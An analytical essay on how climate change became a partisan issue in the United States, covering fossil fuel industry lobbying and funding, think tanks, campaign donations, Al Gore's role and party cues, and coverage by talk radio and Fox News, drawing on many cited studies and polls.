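Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the history for AI Impacts, thinks the split was avoidable. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, he argues that climate scientists and environmentalists allied themselves with Democrats while neglecting Republicans who were still receptive, and that several flawed attempts at legislation then gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans. He considers the energy tax and Kyoto the two main failures, because the energy tax taxed the wrong thing and the Senate had already rejected Kyoto's terms.

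An online critique, *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and were each strong enough to win the backing of a major party. On this account, the conflict reached a crisis in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed measures that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. The reviewer also complains that Heninger never says what a better strategy would have been, or where environmentalists could have found a Republican to champion their cause as Al Gore did.

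The reviewer is right on one point. Bad drafting cannot have started the resistance, because Bush's officials were resisting binding limits by 1989, four years before Clinton proposed the energy tax. Some of the bad drafting was itself a response to resistance, since a direct carbon tax would have provoked the coal states even more. The energy tax may have polarized politicians, but it does not seem to have divided voters much. Four years after it failed, strong Democrats and strong Republicans were still only 5 to 9 points apart on whether warming was real.

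The claim that *any* binding limit would have split the parties goes too far, though. Large majorities of both had voted for binding limits on CFCs and sulfur. Britain took on a binding target under Kyoto, and its Conservative Party kept supporting climate policy for many years. Heninger emphasizes such comparisons. The reviewer answers that it is hard to generalize from other countries to the United States. Britain did have an unusual advantage, because its power companies were already replacing coal with cheaper gas.

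Conflicting interests also explain why there was a fight better than they explain why it was between the parties. Senator David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, stopped the energy tax in 1993, and a Democrat from a coal state led the Senate against Kyoto's terms in 1997. Both were defending their regions, much as Midwestern politicians had over acid rain. This kind of opposition could become Republican only if the politicians switched parties or Republicans won their seats. The latter happened in Oklahoma in 1994, when Boren left the Senate and voters replaced him with Jim Inhofe, a Republican who later brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to dispute global warming.

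## Industry and foundation money against climate policy, 1989 to the 2010s

Politicians from coal and oil states had their own reasons to oppose limits on emissions, but they were too few to control Congress. Starting in 1989, companies that sold or burned a lot of fossil fuel organized to win over everyone else. Researchers use the term *climate countermovement* for these companies and the trade associations, foundations and think tanks that worked alongside them.

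Companies and foundations in the countermovement gave money to trade associations and think tanks, which commissioned reports, promoted experts and bought advertisements. This work could reach reporters, voters and legislators quickly. On July 14, 1989, the Global Climate Coalition, a new business lobby, released a study it had commissioned. The study forecast that cutting carbon emissions by 20% by 2000 would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Thirteen days later, the coalition told Congress that the evidence of harm was inconclusive and that the United States should not act alone.

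### The Global Climate Coalition

In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) reconstructed the history of the Global Climate Coalition from tax filings, archives, interviews, testimony and 842 press mentions. The National Association of Manufacturers set up the coalition in June 1989 with 16 member organizations. The Montreal Protocol had just forced chemical companies to accept cuts, and the founders wanted to prevent similar cuts to carbon emissions. Two years later the coalition had 79 members.

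Oil companies were never a majority of the coalition's members. On average, electric utilities made up about 22%, coal, steel and railroad companies together another 22%, and oil and gas companies 15%. Grist also lists General Motors, Ford and Chrysler as members. But the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, represented all the large oil companies inside the coalition. Outsiders still do not know which members had the most influence.

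By 1990 the coalition had settled on its main arguments: the science was uncertain, emissions cuts would damage the economy, and developing countries had to take part. Brulle thinks it demanded that developing countries take part because they were certain to refuse. When the 1992 climate treaty came out without binding limits, the coalition urged the Senate to approve it.

In December 1995 the coalition's own scientists told it in an internal memo that virtually all the scientific arguments of the leading sceptics were false, but it kept using them. The next year it joined an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter that had found a human influence on the climate, and accused him of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. Governments endorsed the IPCC's report anyway, and one IPCC official called the attack "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition in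 October 1996.

The coalition had more success with arguments about cost. Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote several of its studies, later admitted that they deliberately ignored the cost of doing nothing. In 1997 its lobbyists met members of Congress every week and helped Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel collect support for their resolution against a treaty like Kyoto. Every Democrat who voted supported the resolution. Lobbying may have strengthened resistance to a treaty, but in 1997 it did so in both parties, so it cannot by itself explain why they later divided over climate policy.

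That autumn the coalition and other trade associations ran a $13 million advertising campaign with the theme "It's not global and it won't work". This was more than the $8.3 million the coalition recorded spending from 1994 until it closed. William O'Keefe, its chief executive, believed the advertisements had turned the public against the treaty. But the surveys Krosnick and colleagues took before and after that autumn show almost no change in the national averages. The advertisements may have cancelled out Clinton's campaign for the treaty, or neither may have had much effect.

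After Kyoto, coalition officials tried to raise money for another campaign, but most members saw no need because they expected the Senate to block the treaty anyway. Most of the big oil and car companies left over the next few years, partly under pressure from shareholders. The coalition faded away in 2001, soon after George W. Bush abandoned Kyoto. In talking points for a White House meeting that June, officials credited the coalition's "input" as part of the reason for his decision. But they had reason to flatter their visitors, and Bush also knew that the Senate had rejected Kyoto's terms.

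### Two plans to change public opinion

In 1991 electric utilities tested a campaign aimed directly at voters. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, sponsored a group called the Information Council for the Environment, which set out to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Climate Denial Ad Campaign* reproduces its letters and advertisements from three test cities: Fargo in North Dakota, Flagstaff in Arizona and Bowling Green in Kentucky. One advertisement read, "Who told you the earth was warming…Chicken Little?" The radio host Rush Limbaugh recorded another. People who asked for more information received a letter by Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who thought the danger exaggerated.

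The group had a proposed budget of half a million dollars and began with a survey to find out whom it could persuade. Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Test Denial Campaign Plan and Survey* describes two promising audiences: older, less-educated men from larger households, and younger women on low incomes. Neither description mentions a party, which suggests that the utilities did not yet see Republicans as their natural audience. The survey also left some respondents more worried about climate change but less inclined to think that legislation was the answer.

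A far more ambitious plan leaked in April 1998. People from API, Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility, had drafted it with staff from conservative groups. SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)* lists the George C. Marshall Institute and Americans for Tax Reform among these groups. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Source Material and Background Information* (2015), the plan was to generate news coverage of scientific uncertainty that would lead the public "to raise questions with policymakers".

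The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* defined victory as, among other things, average citizens recognizing "uncertainties in climate science". The goal was to convince a majority of the public, "including industry leadership", so the planners evidently could not count on executives to share their view. They intended to measure public opinion before the campaign began and again as it went on.

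The plan was a draft, so it is better evidence of what these people wanted than of what they did. If they carried it out, it did not work quickly. In 2001 Gallup found that majorities of both parties still blamed warming mainly on human activity.

### Exxon's forecasts and its reply

Exxon has drawn more criticism than other companies because its own scientists had forecast the warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. The average forecast was for warming of about 0.2°C per decade.

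Exxon cut its climate research budget in the 1980s. In written testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran cited an Exxon document from 1988–89 that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and a 1989 strategy memo that advised putting more weight on costs and "political realities". Exxon supported the Global Climate Coalition, and after merging with Mobil in 1999 it also funded many think tanks. *Smoke, Mirrors & Hot Air*, a 2007 report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, counted nearly $16 million in grants to 43 organizations between 1998 and 2005. In 2008 the company said it would stop funding several groups whose views on climate change had become a distraction.

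Exxon denies that it set out to deceive anyone and says, according to Time, that it was supporting "legitimate scientific observations" amid "differences on policy approaches". Part of this defence is reasonable. The company's scientists published some of their forecasts in scientific journals, so it did not hide everything it knew, and a company may accept a forecast but oppose a particular treaty. The defence is much less convincing for the 1998 plan, which an Exxon lobbyist helped to draft, because that plan aimed to make the public less sure of the science itself.

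What Exxon knew matters a great deal in judging whether the company was honest, but less in explaining why the parties split. Voters of both parties could see the same advertisements, so the campaign could divide them only if one side trusted the messengers more. The think tanks supplied such messengers.

### Think tanks and the money behind them

Republican politicians and activists already listened to conservative think tanks. *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000), by the sociologists McCright and Dunlap, examines 224 documents on global warming that 14 of these think tanks circulated between 1990 and 1997. About seven in ten disputed the scientific evidence, and about six in ten argued that action would do more harm than good. McCright and Dunlap's *Defeating Kyoto* (2003) argues that the think tanks gained influence after Republicans won Congress in 1994, because the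 new majority was willing to give sceptics a platform.

Brulle also traced the links between industry and the conservative movement. He examined 12 coalitions that opposed climate action between 1989 and 2015. More than 2,000 organizations belonged to at least one, but only 179 belonged to two or more. *Networks of Opposition* (Institute at Brown for Environment and Society, 2019) divides most of these 179 into three clusters: coal, railroads and electric utilities; oil and gas; and the conservative movement. The coalitions brought regular contact between companies that feared for their profits and activists who disliked regulation on principle.

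Conservative think tanks also had ties to most books that played down environmental problems. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of the research, cites a 2008 study by Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman that found such ties for 130 of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005. The books covered environmental problems in general, not only climate change, and a tie does not prove that anyone paid for the author's opinion. In *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*, the NASA climatologist Claire Parkinson complains that people assume sceptical scientists have "been bought off by the oil industry", which she says is not always true. A think tank could instead find scientists who already agreed with it and make them famous.

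Brulle's *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014) is the source of the most widely quoted figure for this funding. It used tax records from 2003 to 2010 to add up the income of 91 organizations that had opposed climate action, and the total was just over $900 million a year. This was the organizations' whole income, though people often quote it as the amount spent on fighting climate policy. Many of the organizations worked mostly on taxes, health care, defence or other subjects, and nobody knows what fraction of the money went to climate change.

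Brulle could trace only $64 million a year, about 7% of the total, to particular foundations, most of them conservative. These grants were not necessarily for climate work either. He also found a growing share of the foundation money came through donor-directed funds such as Donors Trust, which pass on gifts without naming the donors. Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021) returned to the foundations' role with newer data in *Obstructing action*.

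Justin Farrell, another sociologist, examined whether funding affected what the groups wrote. In *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization About Climate Change* (2016), he used software to compare 40,785 texts that 164 organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. He counted an organization as corporate-funded if it had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations. Those organizations were more likely to have written polarizing texts about climate change, and the themes they stressed differed over time from those of the other groups. *Ideological biases in social sharing of online information about climate change* notes Farrell's finding that many sceptical groups shared funding sources.

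Farrell's result could mean that donors shaped the message, or that they picked groups that already wrote what they liked. More detailed data have not settled the question. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* matched think tanks' specific claims with Brulle's funding records, but gaps in the records left only 14 observations.

### Companies that wanted a climate law

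Industry did not stay united against climate policy. In January 2007 ten large companies, including BP's American arm, General Electric, DuPont and Duke Energy, joined environmental groups to launch the US Climate Action Partnership, which called for a mandatory national cap-and-trade system. Duke's forerunner, Duke Power, had belonged to the Global Climate Coalition. Some of these companies, like DuPont in the fight over ozone, expected to do well under the new rules, or at least to do better if they helped write them. ConocoPhillips, one of the largest American oil companies, joined within months, but both it and BP left in February 2010.

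Coal companies had fewer ways to adapt and grew more isolated. Climate Investigations Center's *Coal's Lonely Lobbyists* describes how their aims conflicted with those of businesses that had promised to cut their emissions. One of the coal industry's main lobby groups halved its lobbying budget in 2015. But the Republican Party did not return to supporting climate policy when much of big business did. If the party had simply been following corporate money, its position should have softened as more companies accepted limits on emissions.

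### Did the money move the party or follow it?

The industry's campaign donations went increasingly to Republicans. The shares below come from several news and advocacy sources, most of which relied on federal records compiled by the research group OpenSecrets. CleanTechnica's *Study Finds Statistical Correlation Between Voting Records & Campaign Cash* (2020) reports the 1990 and 2018 shares from an academic study. Reader Supported News' *The Fossil Fuel Industry Spent $219 Million to Elect Trump and Republicans* gives the 1992 and 2024 shares. The 2010 share is calculated from dollar amounts in Roll Call's *Big Oil Spouts Big Money for GOP Candidates* (2010), and the 2020 share is from Inside Climate News' *The Oil Market May Have Tanked, but Companies Are Still Giving Plenty*.

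| Election cycle | Share to Republicans | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63% | Oil and gas donations |
| 1992 | 66% | Fossil fuel donations |
| 2010, to September | 77% | Oil and gas producers' political action committees only |
| 2018 | 88% | Oil and gas donations |
| 2020, before the election | more than 80% | Oil and gas donations |
| 2024 | 88% | Oil and gas donations |

The rows use different categories, so small changes between them mean little. Gigafact's *Does the oil and gas industry contribute much more to the GOP* (2020) puts the Republican share for the whole period since 1990 at only two-thirds, presumably because it counts the money differently. The shift toward Republicans is still clear. They received about four times as many dollars from the industry in 2024 as in 1992, while Democrats received about the same amount in both years.

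Even companies that had supported a climate law donated more to Republicans than to Democrats. In 2010, the year ConocoPhillips left the US Climate Action Partnership, the company's political action committee gave about three-quarters of its donations to Republicans.

Republicans already received nearly two-thirds of the oil industry's donations in 1990, the same year that most Republican senators voted for the acid rain program. These figures weigh against the simplest explanation, that oil money bought the party's opposition to climate policy. Donations on that scale evidently did not keep Republicans from supporting strict environmental laws, at least when the laws did not threaten oil itself.

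In *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues used 28 years of data to test whether donations bought votes or rewarded them, by checking whether members' League of Conservation Voters (LCV) scores fell after the money arrived or before. According to Yirka's *O&G companies reward US representatives who oppose environmental protections* (2020), scores showed no discernible change in the term after a donation, but a 10-point drop in a member's score preceded an average increase of $1,700 in oil and gas donations at the next election.

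That is a small sum in a congressional campaign, but it suggests that companies donated in response to members' votes. Goldberg told DeSmog (*Oil and Gas Firms Reward Politicians When They Vote Against the Environment*, 2020) that there was little evidence of companies using donations to change how members voted.

Donations also depended on who held a seat and who was likely to hold power. An oil company that always backed the industry's defenders in Oklahoma would have switched from a Democrat to a Republican when Inhofe succeeded Boren, without changing its own politics. Before the 2016 election, when Hillary Clinton looked likely to become president, an energy executive told E&E News that his industry was paying to keep Congress Republican because "you put your money where you can make a difference". He worried that a Democratic Senate would let Sheldon Whitehouse summon energy executives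 to hearings. In 2020, when Joe Biden led in the polls, Hart Energy reported that the oil majors were giving more to Democrats.

Fossil fuel donations are also only weakly linked to what politicians say once party is taken into account. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) searched three decades of speeches in Congress for "contrarian" claims, defined broadly to include arguments that climate policy costs too much or that the country needs fossil fuels. A Republican's speech on climate change had a 9.5% predicted chance of containing such a claim, and a Democrat's had 0.77%. For a Democrat whose constituency had unusually many fossil fuel jobs, the chance rose only to 1.24%. The same calculation for a Democrat with unusually large fossil fuel donations gives about 0.9%. Among Republicans alone, the link with donations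 was not statistically significant.

Neither study rules out that the money had some influence, because both compare individual members. Donors and think tanks could have persuaded Republican leaders to oppose climate policy, and other Republicans could then have followed their leaders whether or not they received oil money. Coan and colleagues would count this as an effect of party, and Goldberg and colleagues would see no change after any particular donation. Donors could also influence the whole party by threatening to fund a challenger in a primary, the election in which voters choose their party's candidate. A politician could change position because of such a threat without receiving any money, so donation records would not show the influence.

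The psychologist Joe Árvai, in *How the oil industry and growing political divides turned climate change into a partisan issue*, also doubts that money was enough. He calls the industry's campaign highly effective at discrediting the science but argues that two further things made the issue partisan. One was the habit of dividing the country into red and blue states, which television networks spread during the 2000 election. The other was people's wish to agree with their own side. Árvai overstates how late the change came, since Gallup's polls already showed a gap between the parties in 1997. But his account explains how the same message could persuade Republicans and repel Democrats, which the size of the industry's budget cannot explain.

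## Al Gore, An Inconvenient Truth and the effect of party messengers, 2000 to 2008

Al Gore, whom most Republicans had voted against in the 2000 presidential election, was the best-known advocate of action on climate change in the 2000s. Many writers think his prominence did much to divide the parties on the issue. Even Republicans who knew little about the science could tell from his calls for action that it was a Democratic cause. Political scientists call such a signal from the other party's leaders an *out-party cue*.

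If this explanation is right, Republicans should have grown more doubtful after Gore became prominent, especially those who followed the news closely enough to hear him. A Republican who made the same case should have persuaded more of them.

### The gap before and after the film

*An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary built around Gore's slide show on climate change, came out in 2006. It won an Academy Award early in 2007, and later that year Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC. Every March, Gallup asked people whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The figures below, from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), are the shares who said they had.

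| March | What had just happened | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Gore had lost the election | 61% | 49% | 12 |
| 2006 | The film was about to open | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2007 | The film had won its Academy Award | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2008 | Gore had won the Nobel Prize | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2010 | The House had passed a climate bill under Obama | 70% | 29% | 41 |

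The gap in belief between the parties was 25 points before *An Inconvenient Truth* opened and 34 points in 2008. In March 2007, months after its release, the gap was no wider than before the film. It grew by 10 points over the next year as Democrats' belief rose more than Republicans' fell, though with samples of this size the increase could be chance. Republicans' belief fell most in the year after March 2008, as Barack Obama became the leading Democrat.

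Answers to Gallup's other questions also fit poorly with a sudden backlash against the film. The party gap on whether the news exaggerates global warming rose from 10 points in 1997 to 38 in 2004, two years before the film, and was only about 41 in 2008. The share of Republicans who expected warming to seriously threaten them in their lifetimes rose slightly in 2008.

The case that Gore polarized voters rests on several partisan gaps that widened together. The Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014), which defends this claim against the climate blogger Joe Romm, cites polls from Gallup and Pew. Between 2006 and 2008, Gallup's partisan gap in the share of people who worried a great deal or a fair amount about warming grew from 24 points to 35. Pew's gaps on the cause and the seriousness of warming each grew by 5 points.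 The trend is less likely to be chance because two pollsters found it, but much else happened in those two years, including a new IPCC report and the start of a presidential campaign.

One detail in the polls does suggest that messengers mattered. *Climate-Change Views*, Dunlap's 2008 analysis for Gallup, reports that the share of Republicans who said most scientists believed warming was occurring rose from 39% in 1997 to 56% in 2008, while the share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 34% to 59%. More Republicans had come to distrust the people who reported on the problem, even though the industry's campaigns had not made them more likely to think that scientists disagreed. Most of that distrust developed before 2006, so the film cannot have created it, though Gore's earlier career may have contributed.

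### Who the film reached

Few people who saw the film were likely to be repelled by Gore. Anthony Leiserowitz, a Yale researcher whom the Breakthrough Institute quotes, found that viewers tended to be well-educated liberal Democrats, and were more often women than men. Many were moved, but he thought the film put off at least as many people as it engaged, because they had long disliked Gore. In 2006, 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him. Most of the people the film put off probably only heard about it in the news.

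The economist Grant Jacobsen (2011) found that the film briefly increased purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments for emissions cuts elsewhere. In the two months after the release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film, relative to areas farther away. Jacobsen found little evidence that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later. The purchases are good evidence that the film moved some people to act, but they provide no information about people who didn't go to see it.

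National opinion barely moved after *An Inconvenient Truth*. In Gallup's polls, 58% of Americans blamed human activity for warming in 2006, before the film, and 58% did in 2008. Big Think's summary of several polls two years after the premiere said that people who were already concerned felt more strongly, while many others still paid no attention. That pattern would widen a party gap even if no Republican turned against Gore.

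### Counting the cues

The fullest evidence for out-party cues comes from a 2018 study by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who also wrote the Breakthrough Institute's essay on liberal elites. They analysed three decades of climate stories in large newspapers, on the three main television networks and on Fox News, recording who appeared and what position each took. Politicians appeared in about a quarter of the coverage around the time of Kyoto and in more than half by 2014. People and groups who denied the science never appeared in more than 25% of articles.

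Democrats were also far more visible than Republicans. From 2006 they appeared in a growing share of stories, at times more than half, and 90% to 100% of their messages supported climate science or climate action. Republicans appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in under 10% of stories, and their position was less clear. According to the Breakthrough Institute's essay, under 20% of Republican messages during George W. Bush's presidency cast doubt on the science. In Obama's second term, over 40% opposed either the science or climate policy.

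Much of the climate coverage featured Gore, and The Conversation's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, also by Merkley and Stecula, gives the share.

| Outlet | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest newspapers | 13% | 17% |
| Network television | 16% | 23% |
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |

Jim Inhofe, the Senate's most prominent climate sceptic, appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and in 1% in 2007.

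In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether party cues came before climate scepticism. They combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a longer yearly one from 1986, then compared both with the number of party cues in the news. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats became more prominent in climate coverage, and it was more strongly linked to Democratic cues than to Republican ones.

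They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science expressed more doubt about it. Participants were randomly assigned to see the endorsement, which supports a causal explanation. But they were not a representative sample, and they took part long after the parties had split, so the endorsement may simply have reminded some of them what Republicans were supposed to say.

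The weakest point in the historical evidence is that Merkley and Stecula's news sample leaves out talk radio, where conservative hosts had been attacking Gore and the science since the 1990s. If Gore gave a speech and radio hosts spent the next month ridiculing it, the data would show Republican doubt rising after a Democratic cue, as the theory predicts, even if the hosts had done all the persuading. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, a reply to the essay, the environmentalist George Marshall recalls a professional sceptic telling him that while environmentalists sat writing reports, the sceptics were on conservative radio "day and night".

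Marshall also objects to treating every message as equal. He argues that a sceptic with a good story may persuade more people than a cautious scientist, and that a quarter of all articles is a lot of attention. Merkley and Stecula grant that organized denial may have influenced Republican officeholders, and that Fox was more likely than other outlets to dispute the science. Yet they conclude that politicians and parties "dwarfed" the influence of organized denial. Their data cannot support so firm a ranking, because a think tank that persuades a senator does so before any news story appears.

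Other studies give strong evidence that cues of some kind mattered. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives disagree with scientists. The amount of political news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. If a general distrust of science were the cause, following the news should have mattered equally for both, or for neither.

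Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) used Gallup's data to compare people by how well they said they understood global warming. It found party sorting only among those who were informed enough to be familiar with elite cues. This agrees with Tesler's result, but in the small surveys of autumn 1997, the party gap had grown most among people who said they knew little.

We can't tell from either study whether Gore repelled these voters or conservative leaders attracted them, since anyone who follows the news hears both. In a 2011 study of Gallup data from 2001 to 2010, McCright and Dunlap also found patterns consistent with elite cues, and attributed those patterns to the conflicting messages from both sides.

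### Cause, symptom or target

Politicians had divided over climate change well before Gore's film came out in 2006. By 2002, Guber writes, political consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters. The strongest reason to reject the idea that Gore caused the split is that leaders had largely chosen sides before the film, and voters were already following them. Robert Brulle and Aaron McCright, whom the Breakthrough Institute quotes in order to disagree with them, go further and say that no reputable researcher would claim Gore contributed to the split at all. That is too strong, given the experiment and the growth of several partisan gaps between 2006 and 2008. New Scientist more carefully called him a "lightning rod".

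Gore's opponents had good reason to draw attention to him. Dunlap argued in 2008 that a vigorous conservative campaign against climate advocates, "especially Al Gore", had helped turn Republican leaders into sceptics. In 2010, after a snowstorm in Washington, Inhofe's family built an igloo and named it "Al Gore's New Home". Fox's journalists featured Gore more than three times as often as the big newspapers did, and mentioned *An Inconvenient Truth* in only 28% of climate stories in 2006 and 17% in 2007. Merkley and Stecula treat his appearances on Fox as Democratic cues reaching Republicans, but Fox's editors decided how often he appeared and alongside whom.

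These two explanations are compatible, because attacks on Gore could work only if Republicans already disliked him. Nobody can measure how much narrower the partisan gap would have been if he had stayed out of the debate. Democrats would still have been the party proposing limits on emissions, and the public would probably have come to associate the issue with another of their leaders.

The film may also have affected scientists. Pielke's *The Legacy of Al Gore's "An Inconvenient Truth" 20 Years Later* focuses less on the film's effect on voters than on Gore's appeal to climate scientists to join him in politics, which Pielke says many did. If so, Republicans lost a source of information that had seemed nonpartisan. It is much less clear whether this changed many Republicans' minds.

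### Republicans who made the same case

Gore could have looked for a Republican partner. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor of California, signed a state law limiting greenhouse gases in 2006, the year the film came out. John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, had sponsored bills to limit emissions. In 2008, 35% of moderate and liberal Republicans called global warming a very serious problem (Pew Research Center, 2008), so such leaders had an audience in their own party.

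Experiments suggest that Republican messengers might have been persuasive. The Breakthrough Institute's essay cites one by Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in which Republicans became less sceptical after seeing Republican politicians endorse the scientific consensus. It also cites an experiment in which people became more favourable to genetically modified crops after hearing a former opponent, Mark Lynas, explain why he had changed his mind than after hearing the scientific case alone. But participants in an experiment hear the message once and without a rebuttal, while a real Republican sponsor would face rebuttals from the rest of the party.

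McCain's 2008 presidential campaign is the closest thing to a test. As the Republican nominee, he supported a mandatory cap on carbon emissions, as Obama did. Begley's *GOP vs. Dems* quotes Dunlap and McCright's judgement that his positions were closer to Obama's than to those of almost all Republicans in Congress. If voters simply followed the most prominent person in their party, Republicans should have become less sceptical that year.

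Discover's *McCain v. the GOP, Part Umpteen* (2008) reports a Pew survey in which 49% of Republicans saw evidence that the Earth was warming, down 13 points from January 2007. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who said the effects of global warming had begun fell from 42% in March 2008 to 32% a year later.

This result counts against the hope that one respected Republican could have changed the party's views, but it does not rule out a larger effect from a Republican president. McCain lost, and by March 2009 he no longer spoke for his party. Raloff reported in *(Political) party animals* that Dunlap and McCright had suggested before the election that a McCain victory might be the best chance of winning over sceptics, and that Republicans might harden their position if Obama won and used the science to justify costly policies. Obama won, but his policies cannot explain most of the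 fall in Republicans' belief, which had happened by March 2009, two months after he took office. The share then slipped only to 29% in 2010 and was back at 35% in 2011. Democrats' belief also fell between March 2008 and March 2009, from 76% to 68%, so much of the drop may have had a cause common to both parties, such as the recession.

Dunlap later became sceptical of relying on moderate Republicans. In Common Dreams' *The Real Solution To Climate Polarization* (2016), he argues that a senator such as Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who held "reasonable views" on the climate, would still help keep Mitch McConnell in charge of the Senate, where he would block any climate bill. As an argument about passing laws rather than changing minds, this is strong as long as the party's leaders are opposed. But it leaves out how those leaders might change their position if no Republicans pressed them to.

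Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, came under such pressure after he made an advertisement with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, in April 2008. They sat on a sofa in front of the Capitol and agreed that the country had to act on climate change. A group founded by Gore paid for the advertisement. When Gingrich ran for the Republican presidential nomination three years later, his rivals used it against him, and he called making it one of the dumbest things he had done in years.

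## Talk radio and Fox News, 1990s to 2010s

Republican politicians who called for action on climate change, as Gingrich briefly did, faced voters who often heard conservative hosts ridicule the idea. Those hosts had a national audience long before Gore's film. Researchers have studied Fox News much more closely than talk radio, so the evidence is thinnest for the years when the parties first moved apart.

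### Limbaugh on ozone and warming

Federal rules required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial subjects until regulators dropped the requirement in 1987. Rush Limbaugh took his radio show national in August 1988, weeks after James Hansen testified to the Senate. By the mid-1990s he had an estimated 20 million listeners a week.

Limbaugh disputed the science of ozone loss as well as global warming. In his 1992 book *The Way Things Ought to Be*, he claimed that one eruption of Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, had released more than a thousand times as much ozone-destroying material as all the CFCs ever made. If he had been right, banning CFCs would have achieved almost nothing. But the chlorine from volcanoes is mostly in a gas that dissolves in water, so rain removes most of it before it reaches the ozone layer. CFCs reach the ozone layer because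 they do not dissolve in water.

He treated warming the same way, as a scare that "environmentalist wackos" promoted to expand the government. Listeners who accepted this had a reason to distrust whatever environmentalists or government scientists said next, on any subject.

Some Republicans in Congress shared his doubts about ozone. In 1995 Tom DeLay of Texas, the third-ranking Republican in the House, sponsored a bill to repeal the ban on CFCs. The bill failed, and American companies stopped making CFCs for most uses at the end of that year. The country's most popular radio host evidently could not undo a policy that the industry had already accepted. But climate policy was an easier target, because its supporters still had to get it through Congress, while the ozone treaty was already in force.

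### What cable viewers saw

Fox News went on the air in October 1996. The most detailed study of its climate coverage is by the communication researcher Lauren Feldman and three colleagues. They found 269 hours of prime-time programs from 2007 and 2008 that discussed climate change on Fox, CNN or MSNBC, and two graduate students coded the transcripts. An hour counted as "accepting" if at least 80% of its content conveyed that climate change was real and required significant action. It counted as "dismissive" if at least 80% disputed the reality of climate change, its severity, its human causes or the need to act. Big Think's *Study Maps the Relationship Between Cable News and Climate Change Perceptions* describes the study's methods and results, and DeSmog's *Climate Change Spin A Growing Problem For Fox News* quotes the study's figures for dismissive programs.

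| | Fox News | CNN | MSNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-hours on climate change | 182 | 66 | 21 |
| Accepting | under 20% | over 70% | over 70% |
| Dismissive | nearly 60% | 7% | 0% |

Fox talked about climate change far more than its rivals. In those two years it aired a little over 100 hours of coverage that dismissed climate change, compared with about five on CNN. Fox was also much more likely to book guests who doubted climate change. On CNN and MSNBC, at least 80% of the programs had more guests who believed in it than guests who doubted it.

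The "dismissive" category could include a program that accepted the science but argued against costly action, so the table does not show how often Fox disputed the warming itself. An earlier comparison of Fox and CNN coverage from 1998 to 2004, which Big Think also describes, examined their treatment of the science more directly. Fox's programs stressed scientific uncertainty more than CNN's did, and its anchors expressed doubt more often.

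Advocacy groups have produced more striking numbers from later years, but some are based on very little material. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that 37 of Fox's 40 statements about climate science over six months in 2012, or 93%, were misleading (Scientific American's *Fox News Distorts Climate Science; In Other News, the Pope Is Catholic*). For 2013 it judged 28% of Fox's segments on climate science accurate, compared with 70% of CNN's and 92% of MSNBC's (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science or Spin* (2019)). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, classed 212 of 247 substantial Fox segments from the first half of 2019 as dismissive, but its definition included alarmist talk about climate policies, and the Green New Deal was in the news at the time. These counts used different rules, so they cannot show whether Fox's coverage became more sceptical over time.

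At least once, an editor set the tone. *Study Confirms* (2011), by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reports that Fox's Washington managing editor, Bill Sammon, emailed journalists in December 2009 directing them to cast doubt on whether the planet had warmed. Hosts could also support a climate skeptic without discussing the science. When Jim Inhofe appeared on *Fox and Friends Weekend* after throwing his snowball in the Senate, Guber writes, Tucker Carlson asked why some people were "trying to shut down debate", and his co-host praised the snowball as "well-constructed".

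### Sceptics choose sceptical channels

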